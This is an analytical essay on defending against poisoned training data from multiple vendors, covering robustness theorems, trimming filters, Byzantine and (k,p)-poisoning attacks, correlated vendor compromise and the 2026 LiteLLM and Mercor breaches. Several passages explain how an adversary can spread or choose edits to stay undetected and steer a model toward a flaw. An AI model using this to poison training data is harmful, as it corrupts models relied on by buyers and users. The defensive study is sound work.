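Whole-source corruption is a good model of intruders and hostile owners. An intruder with write access could have changed one item or all of them, and the buyer may never find out which. The buyer doesn't have to guess, because the theorems allow any fraction α of bad items from a corrupted vendor. A model with a limit on α would be riskier here, because a buyer who assumed that at most 5 percent of a delivery was bad would lose the guarantee if the intruder changed 20 percent. Buyers also have the information they need to apply whole-source corruption, since they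 know which vendor sent an item even if they may not know who wrote it.

The whole-source assumption fits rogue workers much less well, because every vendor that hires at scale may have some. Suppose that one account in a hundred is dishonest, independently of the others. A vendor with 200 accounts then has an 87 percent chance of having at least one dishonest account. Across 100 such vendors, ε, the fraction of vendors counted as corrupted, would be about 0.87, even though bad items made up no more than about 1 percent of the pool. The theorems require ε to be below one half, and with vendors of this size that condition fails once about one account in 290 is dishonest. Review lowers ε only if it removes every bad item from a vendor's delivery.

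## A few bad items in many sources

The whole-source theorems treat a partly bad vendor as a fully hostile one, so they still hold when only a few vendors have bad items. If only ten of a hundred vendors deliver any bad items, the buyer can set ε = 0.1 and keep every guarantee, however the bad items were chosen. This approach breaks down when nearly every vendor delivers a few bad items, because ε would then have to be close to 1.

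### How quickly clean sources run out

Suppose each item is bad with probability α, independently of the others. A source of n items is then entirely clean with probability (1−α)^n, which is about 37 percent for α = 0.001 and n = 1,000. The other 63 percent of sources contain at least one bad item, and nearly nine in ten of those contain only one or two. Every source with a bad item counts toward ε, which is now above one half, so the theorems guarantee nothing even though 999 items in 1,000 are good.

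The table gives the share of sources without a single bad item.

| Chance that an item is bad (α) | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To keep ε below one half, n must be below about 0.69/α, or 693 items at α = 0.001. Jain and Orlitsky proved their bound for ε up to 0.4, which lowers the limit to about 510 items. If a vendor delivers 10,000 items, keeping ε below one half requires fewer than one bad item in 14,000.

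Large deliveries protected the buyer from wholly hostile vendors, but here they increase the error bound. As long as αn is small, ε is about αn, so the bound ε/√n is roughly α√n, which grows with n. An item-level method that ignores source labels would have an error of order α. Treating every vendor with a bad item as wholly corrupt therefore makes the bound larger by a factor of about √n. For α = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the whole-source bound is of order 0.003 and the item-level one is of order 0.0001.

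This depends on how the bad items are spread across sources. If the same 0.1 percent of bad items filled one source in a thousand, ε would be only 0.001.

### Bad cells in data tables

Statisticians found that the same arithmetic applies to data tables, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a measured variable. The standard contamination model, which John Tukey and Peter Huber developed in the 1960s, treats each row as either entirely clean or entirely bad. This corresponds to whole-source corruption, with rows as sources and cells as items.

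Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data*, studied what happens when cells go bad independently instead. If 5 percent of cells are bad, fewer than half of the rows are clean once the table has 14 columns. If 1 percent are bad, the same happens at 69 columns. In one of their examples, with 15 columns and 15 percent bad cells, more than 90 percent of rows had at least one bad cell. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, report that one of them remembers the formula behind these figures from seminar talks in Zürich in the early 1980s, where the speakers presented the problem as open.

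Robust methods built for bad rows give less weight to a suspicious minority of rows. They fail when most rows are slightly bad, and they waste data by discounting a whole row because of one bad cell. Calculations that mix columns make the problem worse, an effect Alqallaf and colleagues call the propagation of outliers. They generated two columns of 20 values and made each value bad with a probability of 30 percent. Each column still had a clear majority of good values, and its median stayed fairly close to the true centre. They then replaced the two columns with weighted sums of both. A sum is clean only if both of its parts are, which happens 49 percent of the time, so good values were no longer the majority and the medians no longer showed where the clean data lay.

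Hubert and colleagues describe a limit on any estimate of the data's centre that rotates with the data when the coordinate axes rotate. In a table with d columns, bad cells in about 1/d of each column can move such an estimate arbitrarily far away. Changing one cell per row can move every row onto a distant plane, and spreading those changes evenly over the columns alters only 1/d of each. With 100 columns, 1 percent of each column is enough.

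A vendor's frequency also mixes cells. The share of its documents that contain medical advice is an average over all n of them, so a single bad document contaminates it. But that document can move the share by at most 1/n, because a document either contains medical advice or does not, whereas a cell in a table can hold an arbitrarily large number. One bad item in 10,000 therefore has a negligible effect on a vendor's share, yet a yes-or-no count of corrupted vendors would still include that vendor.

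The statisticians' remedy is to look for bad cells, which is hard to apply to data deliveries. Some bad cells stand out within their column, such as a recorded time of zero seconds for a car to reach 60 miles per hour. Others look odd only beside the rest of their row. In a dataset that Hubert and colleagues discuss, the width recorded for a Fiat 500 Abarth is normal for a car but too small for one with its top speed and acceleration. Data deliveries have no such columns, because the seventeenth document from one vendor is unrelated to the seventeenth from another. The theory also assumes that honest items are independent draws, so the rest of a delivery does not help predict any one of them.

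### Letting honest sources be slightly wrong

Qiao and Valiant's full model already lets each honest source draw its items independently from its own distribution, which may lie up to a total variation distance η from the target. They introduced this source slack to allow for natural variation, such as the different typing errors made by people with wider fingers, but it can also account for bad items.

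Suppose that a source's items are bad with probability α. They then come from the mixture

(1−α)P + αB,

where P is the target distribution and B is the distribution of the bad items. For any event, the probability under the mixture differs from the probability under P by α times the difference between B and P, which is at most 1 in size. The source is thus within α of the target, whatever B is, and B may differ from source to source. With η = α, every source in the earlier example counts as honest again. The buyer goes from ε = 0.63 and no guarantee to ε = 0 and η = 0.001.

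The price is an error of order

η + ε/√n.

Qiao and Valiant's main theorem uses ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of all possible values. Their proofs use total variation, which is half the ℓ1 distance. All distances here are in total variation, and Jain and Orlitsky restate the lower bound in those terms as η + ε/(2√(2n)). For the probability of a single event, Qiao and Valiant's algorithm achieves an error of 3η + 60ε/√n if ε is below 1/900.

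The lower bound means that no estimator can avoid the η term, even when no sources are hostile. The target could be a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 − η or one that does so with probability 0.5 + η. The model allows every source to toss a fair coin in either case, because a fair coin is exactly η away from both targets. If they all do, the buyer sees the same kind of data whichever target is the true one. The targets are 2η apart, so any estimate is off by at least η for one of them, however many vendors there are and however much data they deliver. Qiao and Valiant's full proof combines this argument with their two-coin argument for the ε/√n term.

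Their algorithm allows sources to differ slightly, provided their frequencies lie within a common interval. For a given event, it builds a histogram of how many sources contain the event zero times, once, twice and so on. It then searches intervals of width 4η for one in which honest sources with slightly different frequencies could have produced nearly the same histogram, with an allowance of 2ε for hostile sources. Its estimate is the midpoint of the first interval that fits.

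The buyer can also use both parameters at once. Suppose n = 10,000, ninety vendors in a hundred have 0.1 percent bad items, and the other ten have 5 percent. If η has to cover all of them, it must be 0.05, and the error is of order 0.05. If the buyer instead sets η = 0.001 and counts the ten worse vendors as hostile, which doesn't require knowing which ten they are, the error is of order 0.001 + 0.1/100 = 0.002.

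Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, found a similar threshold for single data points, each with its own probability of corruption. Roughly, the best estimators may discard all points above a certain corruption rate, which depends on how the rates are distributed. They assume the rates are known, but a data buyer would have to guess them.

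Natural differences between vendors are a bigger obstacle to using the bound. If 20 percent of one vendor's documents are in French and 5 percent of another's, no target distribution is within less than 0.075 of both. A buyer who wants to treat both as honest must accept η = 0.075, and an error floor of that size makes a few bad items in a thousand irrelevant. The slack model is useful when vendors fill the same order to the same specification, but it guarantees very little when they have different specialities, unless the buyer first limits the comparison to similar documents, such as those in French.

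### Random defects and chosen edits

The slack η covers items that go bad at random, such as tired annotators' mistakes. As stated, it does not cover an intruder who reads a finished delivery and then chooses which items to change. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2020) makes this limit explicit. Its adversary sees the honest items before adding its own sources, but never alters an honest item.

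Edits chosen by an intruder also break the assumption that a source's items are independent draws. The intruder could add documents of some kind to every delivery that happened to contain too few of them and leave the other deliveries alone. The vendors would then agree with one another more closely than they would by chance, and no distribution would produce such deliveries through independent draws.

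For a single pool of data, it matters little whether corruption is random or chosen. An adaptive adversary sees the n drawn items and may alter up to a fraction η of them. An oblivious adversary must choose a distribution within η of the target before sampling begins. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that the two are equivalent. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) had already shown this for adversaries who only add items, and for algorithms that work from statistical queries (estimated averages) rather than individual items.

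This equivalence does not settle the question for vendors, because their data has two levels, items within sources. Even if each complete delivery could be treated as a single draw, an oblivious adversary who corrupts whole deliveries may still rewrite each one based on its contents. That would break the independence between items that the slack model requires.

No published theorem seems to cover the two-level case, in which an adversary edits a few chosen items in every source and also fully controls a fraction ε of the sources. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, come closest. Their data are points in space. The adversary may first shift all the points, as long as the average shift in any direction is at most ρ, and then replace a fraction ε of them with anything. The best achievable error is of the order of the error from the replaced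 points alone, plus ρ. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, had studied a more restricted form of shift and suspected that no fast algorithm could reach the optimum for some well-behaved distributions. Pittas and Pensia showed that existing fast algorithms do reach it once the user enlarges one parameter to allow for ρ.

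Their theorem becomes relevant to vendors if each vendor's frequency for some event counts as one point. Editing a fraction α of a delivery moves its frequency by at most α, so ρ = α. In this one-dimensional case, a direct argument also works:

1. Sort the vendors' frequencies, drop equally many at the top and the bottom, and average the rest. The result is the trimmed mean.
2. If the adversary controls only the hostile sources, the trimmed mean is off by an amount of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n), plus ordinary sampling error.
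3. Now let the adversary also raise or lower every other frequency by up to α. Since the trimmed mean never falls when a frequency rises, and rises by exactly α when all of them do, these edits can move it by at most α more.

The total has almost the same form as Qiao and Valiant's bound, with α in place of η, and it holds no matter when or why the adversary picked its edits. Applying the argument to every event at once should give a similar bound for the whole distribution. But the number of events grows exponentially with the number of values an item can take, so an efficient version would need its own proof.

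### Fifty edits per vendor

To see how much damage such edits can do, suppose each of 100 vendors delivers 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, recorded as ones and zeros. An unaltered delivery contains about 5,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 50. An intruder then changes 50 zeros to ones in every delivery.

Each vendor's share of ones rises by 0.005, which is one standard deviation. About one honest vendor in six would report a share that high by chance, so no single delivery looks strange. The pooled share also rises by 0.005, to about 0.505, because every vendor's share has moved in the same direction. By comparison, ten wholly hostile vendors in a hundred can shift the estimate by about 0.001.

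The hostile vendors do less damage than the intruder, even though they control far more data, because they can alter fewer items without being noticed. Together they hold 100,000 items, but each can alter only about 100 undetected, or 1,000 in total. The intruder alters 5,000. Each altered item moves the pooled share by one millionth in either case. In this example, chosen edits to ten items in every delivery do as much harm as ten hostile vendors.

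The intruder could shift the data by more than one standard deviation. If it turned 500 zeros into ones at every vendor, all vendors would report about 0.55. They would still agree with one another, and their median would shift too. Comparing vendors reveals only differences between them, so the buyer needs an outside reference, such as data it collected itself, to notice a common shift. Detecting a shift of 0.005 takes about 40,000 trusted tosses, enough to make the shift two standard deviations of the trusted share.

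Random defects do somewhat less harm than chosen ones. If a faulty process replaced 50 randomly picked tosses with ones, about 25 of them would have been ones already, so the share of ones would rise by only about 0.0025.

### When source labels carry no information

In the extreme case, all vendors draw from the same contaminated mixture, (1−α)P + αB. This could happen if contractors at every vendor pasted in answers from the same chatbot at the same rate. All mn items are then independent draws from one distribution, so a buyer could shuffle them into m new piles of n items that would be statistically indistinguishable from the original deliveries. Any method that uses the vendor labels would work just as well on the shuffled piles, so the labels cannot help.

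The item-level error floor therefore applies again in full. In the medical-advice example, the floor is α/2, however many vendors supply the pool. Kearns and Li's limit of α/(1−α) for prediction rules also applies again, because the adversary in their proof can insert its bad examples as independent random draws.

How bad this is depends on α. With 0.5 percent bad items, the limit on a classifier's error is about 0.005, which many buyers could accept. However, the buyer can no longer push the error down with larger deliveries. A hundredfold increase in n cuts the adversary's term by a factor of ten when the bad vendors are wholly hostile, but has no effect when vendors share the same mixture of good and bad items.

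Labels regain some value when vendors have different defects. Suppose each of the 100 vendors gets a different topic wrong. For any one topic, 99 vendors are right and one is wrong, so the wrong one has little effect on the median over vendors. The η term in the bounds allows for the worst case, in which all the defects shift the estimate in the same direction.

### Why the discrepancy filter can reject everyone

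Defects that differ between sources do less harm than shared ones, but they can still make the discrepancy filter of Konstantinov and colleagues fail. The filter's threshold is the sum of two sources' sampling errors, so it shrinks as the sources deliver more data. A real difference between the sources does not shrink and can eventually exceed the threshold.

Suppose each vendor mislabels every item on one topic, a different topic for each vendor, and each topic makes up 0.5 percent of the items. A rule that copies vendor A's mistakes on A's topic and is correct everywhere else matches all of A's labels. It disagrees with vendor B's labels on A's topic, where the rule is wrong, and on B's topic, where B is wrong. Its average loss is therefore 0 on A's data and 0.01 on B's. If the hypothesis class contains such rules, the discrepancy between any two vendors is at least about 0.01.

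As an illustration, if the sampling error is 1/√n, the threshold at n = 10,000 is 0.02, and all vendors should pass. At n = 1,000,000 the threshold is 0.002, so every vendor differs too much from every other and the filter rejects them all. Ordinary training on the merged data would have worked well, since 99 percent of the labels on every topic are correct. If all vendors had instead mislabelled the same topic, they would all have passed the filter, and the model would have learned their mistake.

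Konstantinov and colleagues prove their theorem for honest sources that all follow the target distribution, so this failure does not contradict it. The natural repair is to add 2η to the threshold, because two sources each within η of the target can differ in average loss by up to 2η (for losses between 0 and 1). Other methods need a similar allowance. Jain and Orlitsky note that their algorithm's parameters have to grow with η, and Chen and colleagues include the allowance in the rule for when their filter stops removing sources.

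Rerunning the filter's proof with the wider threshold suggests an excess risk of order

η + ε/√n + 1/√((1−ε)mn),

up to logarithmic factors. It also extends to chosen edits, because altering a fraction α of a delivery changes the average loss on it by at most α for every hypothesis at once. The buyer can then replace η with α.

The original filter works without knowing ε, but the repaired one requires a guess at η, and a buyer who is unsure should guess high. A guess that is too low can make the filter reject every vendor. A guess that is too high gives hostile vendors more room to shift the average loss, but they supply at most a fraction ε of what the filter keeps. With ε = 0.1, raising the allowance from η = 0.005 to η = 0.01 lets them shift the average loss by at most 0.001 more.

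## Concentrated and spread-out poison compared

In the coin example, ten chosen edits in every delivery did as much harm as ten wholly hostile vendors. That result depends on all honest vendors tossing the same coin, which makes a hostile vendor stand out as soon as its share of heads shifts much. Real vendors have specialities, and if honest deliveries differ a great deal, a hostile vendor can send something quite unusual and still pass as honest. Concentrating the poison may then do more harm than spreading it.

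### Variation between sources and within them

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with both kinds of corruption. A fraction ε of the sources is fully poisonous, meaning the adversary may alter every item. The others are partially poisonous, with a fraction α of bad items in each. The learner doesn't know which sources or items are bad, and looks for the model parameters with the lowest average loss on the honest items of the partially poisonous sources.

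Their results depend on the gradient, which records how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training moves the parameters step by step against the gradient. Three quantities determine the error:

- μ is the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises away from its minimum. Formally, the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss.
- ζ² is the variation between sources: the average squared distance between an honest source's gradient and the average gradient of all honest sources.
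- σ² is the variation within a source: the average squared distance between the gradient of one honest item and the average gradient of its source.

These definitions are simpler when the buyer only wants to estimate an average, such as the average rating in a set of product reviews. With the loss (θ−x)²/2 for an estimate θ and a rating x, the curvature μ is 1. Then ζ² is the variance of the vendors' average ratings, and σ² is the variance of the ratings within a vendor's delivery.

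Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss any algorithm can guarantee is of order

εζ²/μ + ασ²/μ.

The first term measures the harm from the hostile sources, and the second measures the harm from the scattered bad items. Both proofs again use two indistinguishable worlds, adapted here to ratings.

For the first term, suppose that 95 vendors deliver only zeros and five deliver only the value 8.7. If the five are hostile, the right answer is 0. But they may be honest specialists, while five of the vendors delivering zeros are hostile and imitating the rest. The honest vendors are then 90 with zeros and five with 8.7, so the right answer is 0.46. Both cases are consistent with a variation of ζ² = 4 between honest vendors. Since the data is the same in both, any estimate is off by at least 0.23 in one of them, which gives an excess loss of about 0.026. If honest vendors could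 not differ this much, the buyer would know that the five vendors delivering 8.7 were hostile.

The second term arises even when no vendor is hostile. Suppose all vendors deliver identical sets of ratings, with 95 percent zeros and 5 percent at 4.4. The high ratings may be bad, or they may be honest while an equal number of the zeros are bad. The right answer is 0 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, so any estimate has an excess loss of at least 0.0066 in at least one of them. Adding vendors doesn't help, because they all deliver the same ratings.

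In this example, having 5 percent bad items shifts the right answer by 0.23. In the coin example, the same percentage could shift the share of heads by at most 0.05. The shift is larger here because the model limits only the variance of honest items, so a few of them can be extreme, whereas a coin toss is always 0 or 1.

### Filtering inside each source and then across sources

Farhadkhani and colleagues match these lower bounds with an algorithm that trims twice. In their setting, each source is a machine that keeps its data and sends gradients to a central server. A buyer who holds all the data can carry out both stages itself:

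1. Compute the gradient of every item at the current parameters.
2. Within each source, take the trimmed mean of each coordinate of the gradient, dropping a fraction α of the items at each end.
3. Do the same across sources, dropping a fraction ε at each end.
4. Move the parameters one step against the result, and repeat.

The excess loss shrinks exponentially with the number of steps until it reaches the floor set by the two terms. The guarantee holds even if the hostile sources send arbitrary gradients, including ones that no dataset could produce.

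Trimming within each source limits how far a few bad items can move an otherwise honest source, and trimming across sources limits the influence of hostile ones. Both also remove extreme but honest data. Neither stage can replace the other, because trimming within a source cannot correct one that is mostly bad, and trimming only across sources leaves in place a shift that every source shares.

The buyer needs upper limits on ε and α to know how much to trim. An older method tries to do without the limit on α. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Distributed Robust Regressions under Adversarial Data Corruption*, fit a linear regression to each batch, estimate from the sizes of the errors how many items are clean, and refit on those, repeating until the result settles. They then combine the batches' estimates by a robust rule, because some batches may be mostly bad. Their method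 covers linear regression with corrupted target values, a much narrower problem than training a language model.

Computation is also an obstacle. For a million items and a billion parameters, the first step of the double-trimming algorithm computes 10¹⁵ numbers, and it must recompute them whenever the parameters change.

### The same number of bad items, placed differently

Suppose 50,000 of the million items from the 100 vendors are bad. The adversary can corrupt every item from five vendors (ε = 0.05, α = 0) or place 500 bad items with each of the 100 (ε = 0, α = 0.05). The table compares the two strategies for μ = 1 and σ² = 1. The main figures omit all constants. The brackets give the proven range, with the lower end from the two-world examples and the upper end from the double-trimming guarantee.

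| Variation between vendors | Five hostile vendors | 5% bad items at every vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Large (ζ² = 4) | 0.20 (0.026 to 4.2) | 0.05 (0.0066 to 0.35) |
| Small (ζ² = 0.1) | 0.005 (0.0007 to 0.11) | 0.05 (0.0066 to 0.35) |

With constants dropped, concentration is worse when ζ² exceeds σ², and spreading is worse otherwise. An adversary gains little by mixing the two strategies, because the bound adds the two terms and each grows in proportion to its share of the poison. The proved ranges in each row overlap, so the theorems do not establish which strategy is worse for these particular numbers. At 5 percent, ζ² must be more than about 54 times σ² for the proofs to guarantee that concentration is worse, and σ² must be more than about 160 times ζ² for them to guarantee that spreading is worse.

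Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that fully poisonous sources are the stronger threat for the same overall fraction of bad items. They reason that the term for scattered items does not contain ζ², and that sources in practice often differ widely. But that term contains σ², so their conclusion requires the differences between sources to be larger than the differences between items from the same source.

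Many groups of vendors would fail this test. In the earlier case of French documents, suppose these make up 20 percent of what half of the vendors sell and 5 percent of what the other half sell. The variance of the vendors' shares is 0.0056, while the average variance within a vendor is about 0.10, or 18 times as much. Although the vendors differ, scattered bad items are the greater danger by this measure. The order reverses if half of the vendors sell only French documents and the rest sell none, because all of the variation is then between vendors.

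When honest vendors fill the same order to the same specification, they differ only by chance. The average of n independent items has a variance of σ²/n, so ζ² is about σ²/n and the first term becomes εσ²/(nμ). Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for sources that share a distribution. With 10,000 items per vendor, ζ² is far below σ²/160, and the proofs establish that spreading the poison is worse in this case. This agrees with the whole-source theorems, in which larger deliveries reduce the harm hostile vendors can do.

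A buyer could estimate ζ² and σ² by computing gradients for a sample of items from each vendor. But the poison would affect these estimates, and a hostile vendor would benefit from making honest vendors seem more varied than they are. Estimates from an earlier round of trusted deliveries would be safer.

### Vendors send data, not gradients

The two-term bound concerns the loss on honest items that the buyer already has. A buyer also cares about loss on new items, which depends on what a hostile source can send. In the Byzantine model, a hostile source can send arbitrary gradients at every step and react to what the others send, whereas under data poisoning it must choose its data before training starts. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that defences against Byzantine sources are also essentially optimal against data poisoning, so the Byzantine source's extra freedom appears to help it little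 on the training data.

Byzantine sources can do more harm on new data than data poisoning can. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the loss on any one example can change when a single honest training item is replaced. A learner that is less sensitive to this replacement has a smaller gap between its loss on the training data and its loss on new data. For convex losses and a robust rule that averages the most mutually consistent gradients, data poisoning adds a term of order ε/(1−ε) to this sensitivity. Byzantine sources add a term of at least order √(ε/(1−2ε)) once they make up a third of all sources. At ε = 0.4, with constants dropped, these terms are 0.67 and 1.41.

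The proof shows why Byzantine sources are more powerful than poisoned data. Half of the honest sources push the parameter up and half push it down. The Byzantine sources push in the same direction as one group but at least twice as hard, which leads the robust rule to discard the other group. They also watch the honest messages and switch to a completely different value if a single honest item changes, which poisoned data cannot do. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for cases where fewer than one third of the sources are Byzantine.

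A buyer that collects the data and trains the model itself faces the weaker threat. This advantage shrinks if a vendor delivers data every month and can test the buyer's latest model before preparing the next batch.

### An attack that depends only on the total

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) defines (k,p)-poisoning, an attack from cryptography that covers both concentrated and scattered poison. In this attack, m parties take turns sending items, and the adversary corrupts k of them. On a corrupted party's turn, the adversary draws the item from a distribution within total variation distance p of the honest one, and its choice of distribution may depend on everything sent so far. Setting p = 1 gives whole-source corruption, and setting k = m gives limited tampering at every source. In the notation used above, k/m is ε and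 p corresponds to α.

The attack steers the training run with items that an honest party could have sent. When the adversary controls the next item, it draws a candidate from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of the training run. If the simulated model has the flaw the adversary wants, such as a wrong answer to a particular question, the adversary sends the candidate. Otherwise, it draws another. Each choice slightly raises the chance that the final model has the flaw, and the attacker's labels are all correct if honest labels contain no errors.

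Suppose that the flaw would appear with probability q without an attack. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, a later version of the work, prove that some (k,p)-attack raises this probability to about

q^(1−pk/m).

For a fixed q, the gain is of order pk/m. An adversary who completely corrupts half of the parties can raise a failure probability from 1 percent to 10 percent, while 5 percent bad items raise it only to 1.26 percent. That figure is the same whether five vendors in a hundred are wholly corrupted or all hundred are corrupted with p = 0.05, because only the product pk/m matters. However, the formula gives a minimum gain that holds for every learner, and an attack designed for a specific learner may gain far more from one placement than from the other.

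The formal theorem in the 2018 version gives a larger gain, from q to at least q + (pk/m)(1−q). For q = 0.01 and half of the parties, this lower bound would be about 0.5. It cannot be right in general, because if no sequence of honest items produces the flaw, then q is 0, and an attacker who sends only items that honest parties might send cannot produce it either. The more general lemma in the same paper supports only the formula in the 2019 version.

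This attack is compatible with Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem, in which the error vanishes as honest sources deliver more data, because the two results make different assumptions about the honest sources. Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all of them draw from the target distribution, so with enough data the probability of a large error becomes tiny without an attack. The attack can only amplify that probability, q. If q is one in a million, corrupting half of the parties guarantees the attacker only a one in a thousand chance of a large error, and this guaranteed chance also goes to zero as q does.

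Mahloujifar and colleagues let each party have its own distribution, which may differ from the one the learner will face. More data may therefore not reduce q. For example, if no vendor covers Icelandic law but users ask about it, the model's answers may depend on chance details of training no matter how much data the vendors deliver, and an attacker can exploit that uncertainty.

The attack is more useful for showing the limits of what any defence can guarantee than as a practical plan. It runs in polynomial time only if the adversary can sample from every party's distribution and predict the model that would result. For a large language model, each prediction could require another full training run.

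### When plain averaging beats a filter

Filtering can also do harm when honest sources differ, because a filter may throw out an honest source for being unusual. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found cases in which a learner does better by averaging the gradients of all sources, including hostile ones. When the sources are equally large, this is the same as training on the merged data.

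Their result covers label poisoning, in which hostile sources change labels but leave the rest of each item alone. This limits the damage. In softmax regression, a standard method for sorting items into classes, an item's gradient is never longer than twice its feature vector, whatever label it has. Peng and colleagues write A for the largest distance between a hostile source's gradient and the average honest gradient, and ξ for the largest such distance among honest sources. Averaging then leaves an error of order ε²A², measured by the squared length of the gradient that remains after training. A robust rule leaves an error of order ρ²ξ², where ρ depends on the rule and is at least ε/(1−2ε) for ε up to one third. (The factor of ε² here, instead of ε as in the two-term bound, comes from measuring variation by the most unusual honest source instead of by the average over sources.)

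When each honest source holds a different class of items, A is of the same order as ξ. Averaging then achieves the best possible error, up to a constant factor, for any ε. With constants dropped, the bound for a trimmed mean across sources is 1.6 times the bound for averaging at ε = 0.1 and six times at ε = 0.3. These are upper bounds, so the difference doesn't prove that trimming performs worse. At small ε, the trimmed mean also matches the best possible order.

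The experiments give more direct evidence. Peng and colleagues trained image classifiers on data from ten sources, one of which had flipped labels. When all sources had similar data, averaging was visibly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression on handwritten digits. When each source held only one class, averaging did best in every model they tried, although the attack still reduced its accuracy.

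They also varied how much the sources differed and how many labels the hostile source flipped. When the sources differed most, averaging beat the robust rules at every flipping rate, even when no labels were flipped. This is probably because a source with the only examples of some digit sends gradients unlike the other sources', and a filter treats them as suspicious.

This result does not justify merging in general. In Konstantinov and colleagues' counterexample, the honest vendors all share one distribution, so comparing vendors exposes an attack that merging would hide. Averaging also has an error floor. The bound on A fails if a vendor can rewrite whole documents, because it can then create items with far larger gradients than a wrong label would produce. The result fits annotation vendors best, when the buyer supplies the documents and the vendor returns only labels.

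A follow-up looks at networks without a central server, where each participant combines its model only with those of its neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the error of a weighted average does not depend on the shape of the network, while the error of robust rules does. Given sufficiently varied data, averaging can win in three situations:

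- The share of poisoned participants in the whole network is smaller than the largest share among any honest participant's neighbours.
- The honest participants form separate groups with no direct links between them.
- The honest participants have few links to one another, and some of them have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

In a test with ten participants, one of them poisoned, averaging stayed robust on both networks the researchers tried. Five robust rules performed much worse than averaging on one of those networks.

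A buyer sees every vendor directly, so it has no such network, but it can run into a similar problem if it compares vendors only with others in the same speciality. Suppose five of a hundred vendors are hostile, and three of those are among the five that sell medical text. If the buyer filters all hundred together, a large majority are honest, but the filter may reject the medical vendors for being different. If it filters the medical vendors separately, most of them are hostile, and if the three collude, the filter will keep them and reject the two honest ones.

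## When several vendors are compromised together

The whole-source theorems already allow corrupted vendors to collude. Their guarantees hold as long as at most a fraction ε of the vendors is corrupted, whether those vendors were compromised separately or together. But this limit is an assumption, and the chance that it fails depends heavily on whether vendors are compromised independently.

### How a shared tool changes the odds

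Suppose a buyer has 20 vendors, each compromised with probability 0.05. The guarantees no longer hold once ten or more are compromised. If vendors are compromised independently, the binomial probability of this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that twelve of the vendors use the same file-transfer tool, and that an intruder has a 1 percent chance of getting in through it and taking over all twelve. The probability of a hostile majority is then at least 1 percent, nearly a million times higher.

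Checking the vendors one at a time would not reveal this shared risk. If the twelve vendors' separate risks were 0.0404 instead of 0.05, the tool would raise each one back to 0.05, so every vendor would look as safe as before. Buying from more vendors does not help if they also use the tool. With 100 independent vendors, the chance that half fail is below 1 in 10³⁷, but if 60 of the 100 share the tool, it is at least 1 percent.

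A shared tool can matter even if only a minority of vendors use it. If five of the 20 vendors share it, five more have to fail separately before the guarantees end. The probability of the guarantees ending is then about 1 in 160,000, still several hundred times what it would be if vendors failed independently.

When 12 of 20 vendors collude, the discrepancy filter of Konstantinov and colleagues makes the training data worse, because it keeps only vendors that agree with at least half of the others. Each hostile vendor agrees with 11 of the other 19 and passes, while each honest vendor agrees with only 7 and is removed, so the buyer trains entirely on hostile data.

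The outcome is much milder if the intruder alters only 0.1 percent of the items at each of the twelve vendors, because a source slack η of 0.001 covers those changes. But an intruder with write access has no reason to alter so few items unless it wants to stay hidden.

### The LiteLLM and Mercor breaches

In March 2026, one piece of software exposed a large number of companies at once, including a data vendor. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives it 97 million downloads a month and a presence in an estimated 36 percent of cloud environments. A hacking group called TeamPCP reached it through another tool:

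1. TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a widely used security scanner.
2. LiteLLM's build system installed the tampered scanner automatically, which exposed credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.
3. On March 24, the group published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software.
4. The malware in them searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent what it found to the attackers.

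According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

Counts of the affected firms differ. The security company CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. CloudSEK cautioned that these organisations were exposed but not necessarily all breached. SOCRadar, another security firm, later reported that most of the 2,500 had probably been hit earlier, through Trivy. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports more than 1,000 potentially compromised organisations. The two men face charges over their alleged roles in TeamPCP.

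The data vendor was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. Nolan wrote that it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

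According to court filings and the hackers' own statements, summarised by The Next Web, the hackers took 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor's customers also worried that the stolen material might show how they select data, what instructions they give annotators and how they train their models.

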